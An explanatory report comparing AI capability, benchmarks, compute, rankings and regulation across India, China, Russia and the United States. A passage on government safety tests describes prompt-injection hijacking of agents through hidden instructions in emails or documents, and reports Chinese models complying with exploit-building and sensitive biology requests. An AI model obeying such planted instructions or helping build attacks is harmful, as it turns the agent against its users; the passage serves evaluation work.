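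Assam's school attendance app shows how a public service can appear to work before anyone has checked it. According to the committee's report, the system "identified and removed" 400,000 ghost students, who existed only on paper. That would save the state a lot on meals, uniforms and textbooks. But the report gives no error rate, and some of the names might belong to real children who had changed schools or whose records didn't match. An independent check would trace a random sample of the deleted names.

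Most of the Home Ministry's answers list what AI "can" do at borders or in crowds, which isn't evidence of use. In one answer, however, the ministry says that AI "is being used for intelligence gathering and counter intelligence", including face recognition, analysis of social media and matching people across databases. This is an official admission of use, but the ministry doesn't identify the agencies or say how often the software picks out the wrong person. The American inventory of federal AI uses wouldn't provide those details either.

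### American products in India

Many Indians use AI that companies in California built. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, which would be about one in nine of the country's internet users. The figure comes from the company and doesn't show what people used the chatbot for. The Indian telecom companies Airtel and Jio have also given customers free subscriptions to American products, Perplexity and Google's Gemini respectively, but having a free subscription doesn't mean a customer uses it.

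Much of the evidence about AI in India is therefore in documents that American companies wrote for a worldwide audience. An OpenAI system card shows what a model could do in tests, but usually much less about how it handles a medical question in Marathi or how many people in Maharashtra asked one. At the February summit, AI companies made voluntary commitments to be more open about real-world use and to improve testing in more languages. Figures for individual Indian languages would be a good sign that they had followed through.

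As in Russia, a product with a local name may be built on a foreign model. A bank's Hindi chatbot may send customers' questions to an American model. Varya, a video generator from one of the 12 groups that the IndiaAI Mission supports, is adapted from a model by China's Alibaba.

### A benchmark study of Indian models

The most systematic comparison of Indian models with foreign ones is by Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. In August 2026 they collected published scores in eight areas, including reasoning, coding, cybersecurity, vision and Indian languages, but ran no tests themselves. They compared four Indian models with four frontier models and with three others that they considered closer in size to the Indian ones. The table shows the best score in each group on some of the main tests.

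| Test | Frontier | "Comparable" size | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.1 | 87.2 | 78.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions, with tools) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 11.2 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 77.1 | 49.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 82.6 | None reported | 71.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software) | 79.2 | 54.3 | None reported |
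| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | None reported | None reported | 98.6 |

All the Indian scores in the table are for one model, Sarvam-105B. Its best result is on a test that frontier developers no longer report, because top models answer nearly every question correctly. It is well behind those models on harder tests, so Business Standard's description of Sarvam as a "frontier model company" is too generous.

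The middle column is a somewhat unfair comparison, because all its scores come from Inkling, a much larger American model. Inkling has about 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time, while Sarvam-105B has 106 billion and uses about 10 billion. Some of the gap in scores may reflect this difference in size, which depends on money and chips, more than the developers' skill.

Agarwal and Jain also rated how mature the *testing* is in each area. They scored each area from zero to two on each of four criteria, which were common tests, participation by frontier developers, independent checks and published Indian results. General reasoning got seven points out of eight and coding got six. Cybersecurity, vision, video and scientific research got two each, with no Indian results in any of them. Six of the eight areas got zero for independent checks.

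Indian languages scored only two out of six, excluding the question about frontier developers. This is the area where Indian models have the strongest case for being better than foreign ones. But Indian developers mostly choose different tests and report their own results, so buyers have little basis for comparing the models.

The index describes its ratings as experimental, and they can mislead. It rates coding as "high" even though no Indian model has a published score on the harder software-engineering tests. The index measures how much testing is public, so it can't show how good the models are.

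Ten of the 12 groups with IndiaAI support had no published results in any of the eight areas. Agarwal and Jain argue that missing scores don't prove a lack of ability, since some groups may not have finished their models or may have kept their results private. They are right, but developers are more likely to publish good scores than bad ones, so a long period without published scores should still lower expectations somewhat. Sarvam's ability is easier to check because the company has released the weights of its two main models, and anyone with enough hardware could run many of the missing tests.

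Agarwal is a deputy director general at the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the national biometric identity system, and Jain was an intern. The authority isn't one of the 12 groups, but Agarwal is still a government official assessing a government program. His charitable reading of the missing scores favors the program. His main recommendation would subject it to more scrutiny, because he wants publicly funded developers to report a minimum set of results and outside evaluators to check some of them.

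The study leaves out safety, which matters because Sarvam plans to use Sarvam-105B in its military work. That work also includes software for interpreting images and other sensor data, and the study found no published vision scores for any Indian model. Sarvam may use separate, specialized models for those tasks, but outsiders can't judge them from public scores.

### Why an open, English-speaking democracy gets so little coverage

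Lack of interest inside India is a poor explanation for why AI there gets less attention than AI in the United States. *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, from CeRAI, a research center at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, found about 80–100 questions on AI in a single session of Parliament in 2024. The committee's report is in English, is free to download and has a lot of material on policing and public services that foreign writers could use.

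The record on AI in India is weakest on failures, which are what incident databases collect. Ministries publish budgets, launch announcements and chip counts, but far less about wrong matches or wrongly deleted names. India's 2025 AI governance guidelines are voluntary, so they don't force companies to publish failures.

Some of what happens with AI in India is easy to miss because it involves American products. A database may list an Indian user's bad experience with ChatGPT under the United States, and a study of ChatGPT's faults doesn't count as a study of India, though millions of Indians use ChatGPT.

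India also gets less attention because it is neither a leading builder of frontier models nor a military rival of the United States. China is both, and Russia is using drones in a European war. These differences seem to explain the lack of foreign interest in Indian military AI better than secrecy does, because American analysts study China's military despite its secrecy.

Secrecy would limit what analysts could find even if they took more interest in India. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) is largely exempt from India's right-to-information law, and the government has never published a national security strategy. Much of the detail on Operation Sindoor therefore comes from press briefings.

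## Comparing AI capabilities between countries

Statements such as "China is seven months behind the United States in AI" are common, but they rarely explain what is seven months behind what. The answer could differ for the two countries' public chatbots, their companies' internal models, their chips and their armies. A comparison that readers can check takes four steps:

1. Decide what to compare.
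2. Choose a measure, and find out who designed it and who ran it.
3. Match the dates, including the date of the test.
4. State the uncertainty, preferably as a range.

The first step matters most, because good evidence for one comparison may be useless for another.

| What is compared | Usual evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Best released model | Benchmark scores | Stronger models that companies keep to themselves |
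| Best internal model | Company disclosures and leaks | Nearly everything about Chinese companies |
| Compute | Chip sales, power use, data centers | Whether the chips are busy |
| Adoption | Numbers of users, volume of text processed | What people accomplish with AI |
| Military effect | Exercises, combat, supply records | How much of the result is due to AI |

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was recently the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The model processed about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in 30 days, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This is evidence that developers like cheap Chinese models, but not that China leads in adoption, because many customers of American companies buy from them directly rather than through OpenRouter.

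The size of the gap can also depend on the measure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 9% in May, 6% in June (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026) and later about 3%. But Stanford HAI, using a different ranking, had already reported a gap of 2.7% in March. Percentages like these are also hard to interpret, because a model that gets 97% of questions right makes three times as many mistakes as one that gets 99%.

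Scores from different dates can be hard to compare because the tests change as well as the models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August, according to SemiAnalysis. By November, Artificial Analysis listed it at 32 because the company had introduced a new version of the index with different tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B similarly went from 52, the score Willison (2026) reported in August, to 20.

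### Working out a lag in months

Researchers calculate a Chinese model's lag by finding the first American model that reached its score and counting the months between the two releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a good example because two governments tested it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in 2026.

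CAISI combines benchmark results using a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it rated that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

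GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. The table shows which American models performed similarly in tests by CAISI and by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Similar American model | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
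| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | nearly 7 months |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would make the lag about two months or less. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, so the lag on that test was more than four months. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about four to seven months behind in government tests, though its developer's coding results suggested a shorter lag.

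Small differences in scores can also greatly change estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, a score of 145.05. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, the first American model above that was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, so the lag was almost seven months. But Kimi's true score could plausibly have been as low as 142.80. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 142.67. If Kimi's score had been at the bottom of its range and o1's had been 0.13 points higher, the lag would have been more than ten months.

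A gap in points doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months either. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, according to Epoch AI. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Unusually large improvements released by American companies this year may explain the difference. A big release immediately widens the gap in points, while the lag in months starts small and grows until a rival catches up.

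### The newest results

Kimi K3's release in July prompted the most dramatic claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on K3's first place in a ranking of front-end coding, where people vote for the web pages they prefer. The result was real, but it covered only front-end coding. K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

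K3 was also far behind the strongest American models in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. In a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

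Chinese systems have caught up on some tests. In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, NDTV reported. A perfect score is strong evidence of ability in competition mathematics, but the contest can't show which of two systems is better if both get one. It also covers much less than FrontierMath, so the perfect scores are consistent with Kimi K3's weak result on that test.

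In November Moonshot's K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index with 46 points, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026) lists a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, apparently on the same version of the index. In April, on an older version, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models only six points behind GPT-5.5. The gap may have widened, or the tests in the newer version may separate the best models more clearly.

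Other recent estimates vary widely. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, put the leading ones two to five months behind closed models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). That figure compares types of model more than countries, since some open-weight models come from outside China and some Chinese models are closed. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three months behind. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

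Independent testers have published far less on Indian and Russian models. The 11 leading open-weight models that Artificial Analysis compared in November came from China, the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. All the foreign models named in NIST's recent list of CAISI publications are Chinese. Developers' own scores allow a rough estimate of India's lag. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Sarvam-105B scored close to what OpenAI had reported for o3-mini about a year before Sarvam-105B came out. The true lag is probably longer, because Sarvam-105B does much worse on harder tests. Russian developers often cite MERA, a set of Russian-language tests from an industry alliance that includes Sberbank, which develops GigaChat. An outside tester would be needed to show how GigaChat compares with Claude or Qwen.

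### Safety tests of Chinese models

The same government institutes also tested how easily people could misuse the Chinese models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, such as those for help with sabotage. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

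GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document trick an AI agent into working for an attacker. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. CAISI's software also designed attacks tailored to each model. These worked sooner on GLM-5.2 than on the closed American models, but later than on other open-weight models.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their companies' filters switched on, but it ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its online service. This is a reasonable way to study misuse, because criminals can download GLM-5.2 too. However, Z.ai's own chatbot may be safer than the results suggest.

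CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American AI, so there is reason to check its work. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results, and it has published findings that favor Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI's similar results for GLM-5.2 also support CAISI's findings, although the two institutes work closely together.

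### What distorts the scores

A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions or very similar ones. Comparing its results on public and private tests can reveal this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 81% to 75%. On the private PortBench, it led by 78% to 42%. The wider gap could mean that GLM-5.2 had trained on public test material, but PortBench also tests a different skill, rewriting programs in another language, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at that.

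Scores also depend on the testers' settings. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use the instructions that Z.ai recommends. The model's score for attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine was 21% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint report on K3 two weeks later. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore mean little if different people ran the tests.

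Most of the tests are in English, which may put Chinese models at a disadvantage. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models could do better on Chinese-language tasks. Those tasks would matter more to a hospital in Chengdu than science questions in English. Testing in English could disadvantage Indian models even more, since comparable tests in Indian languages are scarce.

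Rankings of AI models can reverse when cost is taken into account. GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages, according to 凤凰网, and its output cost $4.40 per million tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. But price per token is a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less per token than GPT-5.4 mini for output but more than twice as much for new input. On tasks that both models solved, it was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

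Unreleased models make any comparison of public models incomplete. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months in April by comparing Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. The writer raised the estimate to about six months because Anthropic was already using its stronger Mythos model internally in February. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but outsiders know less about them.

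Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. It could help a developer catch up quickly, at least in subjects where the other model answers freely. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results in hacking. This is plausible because American services block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer examples to copy, but Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on such tasks. Distilled abilities are still real, and benchmarks should count them. But a developer whose progress depends on access to American models could fall further behind once that access ends.

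### Estimating compute

No government publishes a count of a country's AI chips, so analysts estimate compute from sales, smuggling cases and data centers. The table shows a rough estimate of the compute China added in 2024. It converts each kind of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing their theoretical speeds at 16-bit precision. American export rules and Chinese production have changed a lot since then, so the table is more useful for showing the method than for giving a current figure.

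| Source of chips in 2024 | Estimated number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sales of Nvidia's H20 | About 1 million | 150,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 10,000–300,000 |
| Huawei's Ascend 910B | 200,000–500,000 | 75,000–190,000 |
| Total | | 235,000–640,000 |

The smuggling range comes from a 2025 CNAS report by Grunewald and Fist, whose median estimate was 140,000 chips. In the table, "several hundred thousand" is entered as 300,000, and every smuggled chip is assumed to be as fast as an H100. The H20 and Huawei figures are industry estimates. The total leaves out older chips, smaller Chinese manufacturers and computers Chinese companies rent abroad. For comparison, the research company Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024.

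The conversion also depends on what people use the chips for. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on processing speed, but gave it slightly faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chatbot can respond. Measured by memory speed, a million H20s would be worth more than a million H100s, and the total would be several times higher than when measured by processing speed. China would therefore look much weaker at training new models than at running existing ones.

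Data centers offer a partial check. An H100 needs about 1.3–1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site with 100 megawatts could run roughly 60,000–75,000 of them. Satellite images can show a site's cooling equipment and power connections, but not how many chips are inside or whether anyone is using them. Yu told China Daily that China had built a lot of capacity, but not all of it was easy for developers to use, partly because different Chinese chips need different software.

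The compute used to train a single model is easier to estimate if the developer publishes enough details. The usual formula is six calculations per active parameter (those the model uses for each token) for every token of training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ and labels that figure "confident". It puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶, about 150 times as much, but calls that estimate "speculative" because xAI discloses less. On this measure, outsiders know more about some Chinese models than about their American competitors.

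India and Russia are harder to place, because the IndiaAI Mission's chip count leaves out private chips and Russia's one-exaflop target is ambiguous.

### How one ranking places India and Russia

National AI rankings combine many measures into one score, so their results depend heavily on what the authors include and how they weight it. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, based on 2023 data, is relatively simple. It gives equal weight to four subjects:

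- digital infrastructure
- education and labor policy
- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics

On a scale from zero to one, the United States scored 0.77, China 0.64, Russia 0.56 and India 0.49. India ranked 72nd of 174 economies.

Russia ranks above India here partly because the index mostly measures conditions across a whole population, such as internet access and schooling. Having many AI engineers does little to raise a large country's score if most of its people have poor internet connections. The index also excludes the quality of a country's AI models and its military use of AI. It measures how prepared an economy is to adopt AI, so Russia's rank does not show that it is ahead in AI.

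If the IMF added the total number of AI developers as a fifth subject and weighted all five equally, the original four would make up 80% of the score. Russia's lead over India from those four would shrink from 0.07 to 0.056. India would move ahead overall if it beat Russia by more than 0.28 on the new subject, which is quite possible given how many software developers India has.

Other rankings place India higher. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which also covers talent, research and commercial activity, put India tenth and Russia 31st in 2024. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool later put India third. India's position varies from 72nd to third because the rankings measure different things, not because India improved, so people who quote one of them should explain what it measures.

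### Why no benchmark measures military capability

Some analysts use benchmarks to judge military AI because they have little other evidence. CNAS' *Red Lines* (2026) points to coding tests on which Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored roughly 50–56%, and concludes that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It adds that power needs and slow responses have limited wider use. The models can plausibly support office work such as summarizing reports, but coding scores are weaker evidence that they can help plan operations, because a coding test sets a fixed problem with a reliable way to check the answer, while a commander has incomplete information and an enemy who reacts.

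The simulated network attack that K3 completed once is closer to a military task, but the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A benchmark for a whole army would also have to test its radios, maintenance crews and officers, and no army would let outsiders test them all.

Military exercises can show whether troops can use a system under pressure. They are most informative if the opposing side is free to win and the organizers publish the failures. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in 2002, the opposing force "sank" much of the US fleet early on, and the organizers brought the ships back and continued under tighter restrictions. A report that mentioned only the final result would have left out the early losses, which were the most useful finding.

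Combat is a harsher test, but many things affect the result. If an Indian shell destroys a Pakistani gun, the reason could be good software, a spy, a drone operator or luck. Comparing similar units with and without the software would help isolate its effect, but armies rarely publish such comparisons during a war.

Logistics can matter more than the quality of the AI. In September 2025 Russia launched about 5.5 times as many simple Molniya-2 drones as Lancets. If more than 18% of the Molniyas hit something, they scored more hits than the Lancets, even if every Lancet hit its target. The number of hits doesn't fully measure military effect, because Lancets may have destroyed more valuable targets. To judge either drone's effect, an analyst would also need to know how many Russia can build each month, how many trained operators it has and how quickly it can replace parts that sanctions make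 scarce.

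## Comparing AI rules and their enforcement between countries

Comparisons of countries' AI rules, like comparisons of AI models, depend heavily on what is compared. A government can publish many AI policies and enforce none of them, or it can restrain companies through general laws that don't mention AI. Asking the same five questions about each country makes these differences easier to see.

| Question | China | India | Russia | United States |
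|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is binding? | Rules on public AI services and synthetic content; parts of the Cybersecurity Law | General data and internet law; the AI guidelines are voluntary | A 2026 framework law on large models; general law | State AI laws, general federal law, orders to federal agencies |
| Who enforces it? | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The IT ministry and existing regulators | Federal bodies, under by-laws due from autumn 2026 | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, courts |
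| What must be disclosed? | Filings to the CAC; labels and filing numbers to the public | Labels on realistic AI-generated content; cyberattacks to CERT-In | Proof of conformity from models seeking special status | Civilian agencies' AI uses; large developers' safety frameworks, in California |
| Is the military exempt? | Yes, from the rules on public services | There is no binding general AI law; agencies can get exemptions from data law | Unclear | Yes, from civilian rules, but it has its own directive |
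| What happened in a documented case? | The CAC acted against 3,500 AI products in 2025 | The IT ministry dropped a permission requirement after two weeks in 2024 | Police used face recognition to catch a protester in 2019 | A pharmacy chain accepted a five-year ban on face recognition in 2023 |

The cases show what each system can do, but not how often it does it.

### China and the United States

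Neither country had a comprehensive national AI law as of 15 August, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026). China instead has binding rules for particular services, including rules on deepfakes from 2022, on generative AI from 2023 and on labeling synthetic content from September 2025. Amendments that added AI to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026.

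The CAC enforces its rules. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. These are the regulator's own figures, and they don't show how many products it missed or punished wrongly.

In the United States, President Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, lists more than 90 actions, most of them tasks for the government rather than duties for companies. States have gone further, with California requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it would include xAI's Grok 4 but not DeepSeek's V3.

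General laws can also restrict AI. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, under consumer-protection law, of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the AI Action Plan. Enforcement can therefore weaken even if the law stays the same.

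### India's guidelines

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and rely on existing laws instead of proposing a new AI act. They also propose a national database of AI incidents and an AI safety institute. A working incident database would be especially useful because the international ones contain few Indian cases.

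A company that ignores India's AI guidelines faces no penalty for that alone, but it may still break another law. Since February 2026, India's internet rules have required labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Directions from 2022 give organizations six hours to report attacks on AI systems to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. They don't cover a welfare program that wrongly rejects someone when no attack was involved. India has had a data protection law since 2023, but most of its duties don't apply until May 2027.

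The ministry briefly tried a stricter approach in March 2024. After Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered officials, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit permission before releasing "under-tested" AI models. Start-ups protested, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to require this. Two weeks after issuing the advisory, the ministry replaced it with one that didn't require permission. A researcher who found only the first version could wrongly conclude that India licenses AI models.

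### Russia's light law and growing central control

Russia's first AI law began as a much stricter proposal. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes a spring 2026 draft that would have required operators to test their systems for illegal uses and federal agencies to check the security of "trusted" models. According to Pepeliaev Group, a Russian law firm, the final version dropped the provisions on trusted models and the detailed liability rules, and it covers large foundation models instead of the whole AI market. The government also gave up on banning foreign models, according to CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026).

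President Vladimir Putin signed the law, No. 243-FZ, on 26 July. It has only 13 articles (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). The law firm Denuo says in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the law works mainly as an incentive for developers. For example, it lets them train Russian models on publicly available material without infringing copyright, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026).

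The law covers models that have at least a billion parameters and can do many intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). That threshold is low enough to include some models that run on phones. But even the largest versions of YOLOv5, the image-recognition program reportedly found in Russia's V2U drone, have fewer than 150 million parameters, so the law would not cover that program whether or not it exempts the armed forces.

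The law also gives the state more influence over developers by creating two special categories of model. Sputnik's *俄国家杜马通过人工智能监管法案* (2026) describes a "sovereign" model as one that a Russian company develops, fully controls and runs in Russian data centers. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but can include foreign open-source components. Both types need confirmation that they comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". In return, their developers get state support, including access to government data.

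The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees this as a way to bring AI models into Russia's censorship system. That seems plausible, but how strong the control is depends on rules that are still to come. Developers can do without the special status if it only brings subsidies, but it could become almost compulsory if ministries and banks later have to use approved models. Stricter criteria take effect in March 2027, and few models may meet them, because nearly all major Russian models are based on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). That probably understates the work of Sberbank and Yandex, which train their own models.

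Control is also moving toward the Kremlin through the presidential AI commission that Putin created in February. The police face few AI-specific limits. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found in July 2026 that Russian police and courts used AI at nearly every stage of criminal cases, under general laws not written for it. Nikolay Glukhin's arrest in the Moscow metro, the 2019 case in the table, is an early example of police using AI.

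### What each state says about autonomous weapons

The rules above mostly concern civilian AI. For weapons, the United States has an internal Pentagon directive, while China and Russia have set out their definitions in papers for UN talks on conventional weapons. These papers are statements of diplomatic position and don't bind either country's army.

| Country | Operative words | What follows |
|---|---|---|
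| United States (Directive 3000.09, 2023 version) | An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | Such weapons are allowed, usually after a senior review |
| China (2018 paper) | Autonomy means "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | China supports a ban on using weapons that meet this and four other conditions |
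| Russia (papers for the same talks) | A system "other than ordnance" that works "without any involvement of the operator" | Russia considers existing law sufficient |
| India | No comparably precise public definition is easy to find | India opposes a binding treaty as premature |

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although people often say it does. A commander could satisfy the directive by choosing the area, the time and the type of target in advance. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review by senior officials if there is an urgent military need.

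China's definition is much narrower. It sets five conditions: the weapon is lethal, is autonomous, can't be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Analysts generally think a weapon must meet all five, so one that fails any of them would escape the ban.

The three countries' definitions would treat a simple attack drone differently. Suppose an officer sends the drone to a chosen area, where its software finds a truck and steers the drone into it. The drone has no radio link and doesn't learn during the flight. Under the American definition, it is an autonomous weapon. The Chinese ban would not cover it, because it attacks only vehicles and doesn't learn. Russia could say it is ordnance, since it explodes on its target.

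China can therefore support a ban while continuing to build nearly everything an army would want. Commanders have little use for a weapon that attacks anything and can't be stopped, and international law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. China's 2018 proposal also covered only the use of these weapons, so countries could still have developed them. In 2022 China added that acceptable autonomous weapons must stay under human control and that people must be able to stop them. A treaty that made this binding could restrict much more than the ban would, depending on what "human control" meant.

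The American definition covers far more weapons than China's, but the United States doesn't propose to ban them. Which country looks stricter therefore depends on whether we compare their definitions or their support for a ban.

India's position is harder to establish from official texts. In 2024, its armed forces introduced guidelines for evaluating AI, based on principles such as reliability and transparency. Senior officers say that commanders remain responsible for lethal decisions and that AI needs to be tested as rigorously as other weapons, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026).

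### The student study for UNIDIR

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) commissioned the April 2026 study by Grantland and colleagues, who are student fellows at the University of Pennsylvania and describe their findings as preliminary. The study covers the United States, China, Russia, India, France and the United Kingdom.

The study's main conclusion is that concern about falling behind other countries has become the biggest reason for military use of AI. All six countries fit this explanation, but they are all major military powers with rivals. The study would need to include countries without serious rivals to show that rivalry explains the military use of AI.

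The students recommend an international resolution to keep AI from making key decisions about nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. They also want a human to approve any autonomous decision to kill. The second rule would prohibit the drone in the example, because without a radio link nobody could approve its choice of truck.

The study is a useful introduction, but its details need checking. It says that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons, but their November 2024 agreement covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The study also credits Bondar's report on Russian command software to two other researchers. It says that many of India's more than 100 military AI projects are "already operational", but the official reports show only that projects were completed. Because UNIDIR was involved, others could easily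 cite these details as UN findings.

### Testing a scoring system for national rules

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a more systematic way to compare countries. An evaluator first lists a country's official AI laws, policies and guidance up to a fixed date. The evaluator then scores them from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive) on questions grouped under 25 criteria, citing the text behind each score. The criteria fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the total:

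- risk and safety
- effectiveness and feasibility
- scope
- people's rights
- social and economic benefits

The paper covers China, India and the United States but not Russia, and it doesn't give any country a total score. None of its criteria is specifically about military use.

Changing the category weights can change which country ranks first. The table shows two invented countries, with "effectiveness and feasibility" as the enforcement category. When that category's weight rises to 50%, the other four share the remaining 50% equally.

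| | Enforcement | Average of the other four | Total at 20% | Total at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Country B | 5 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

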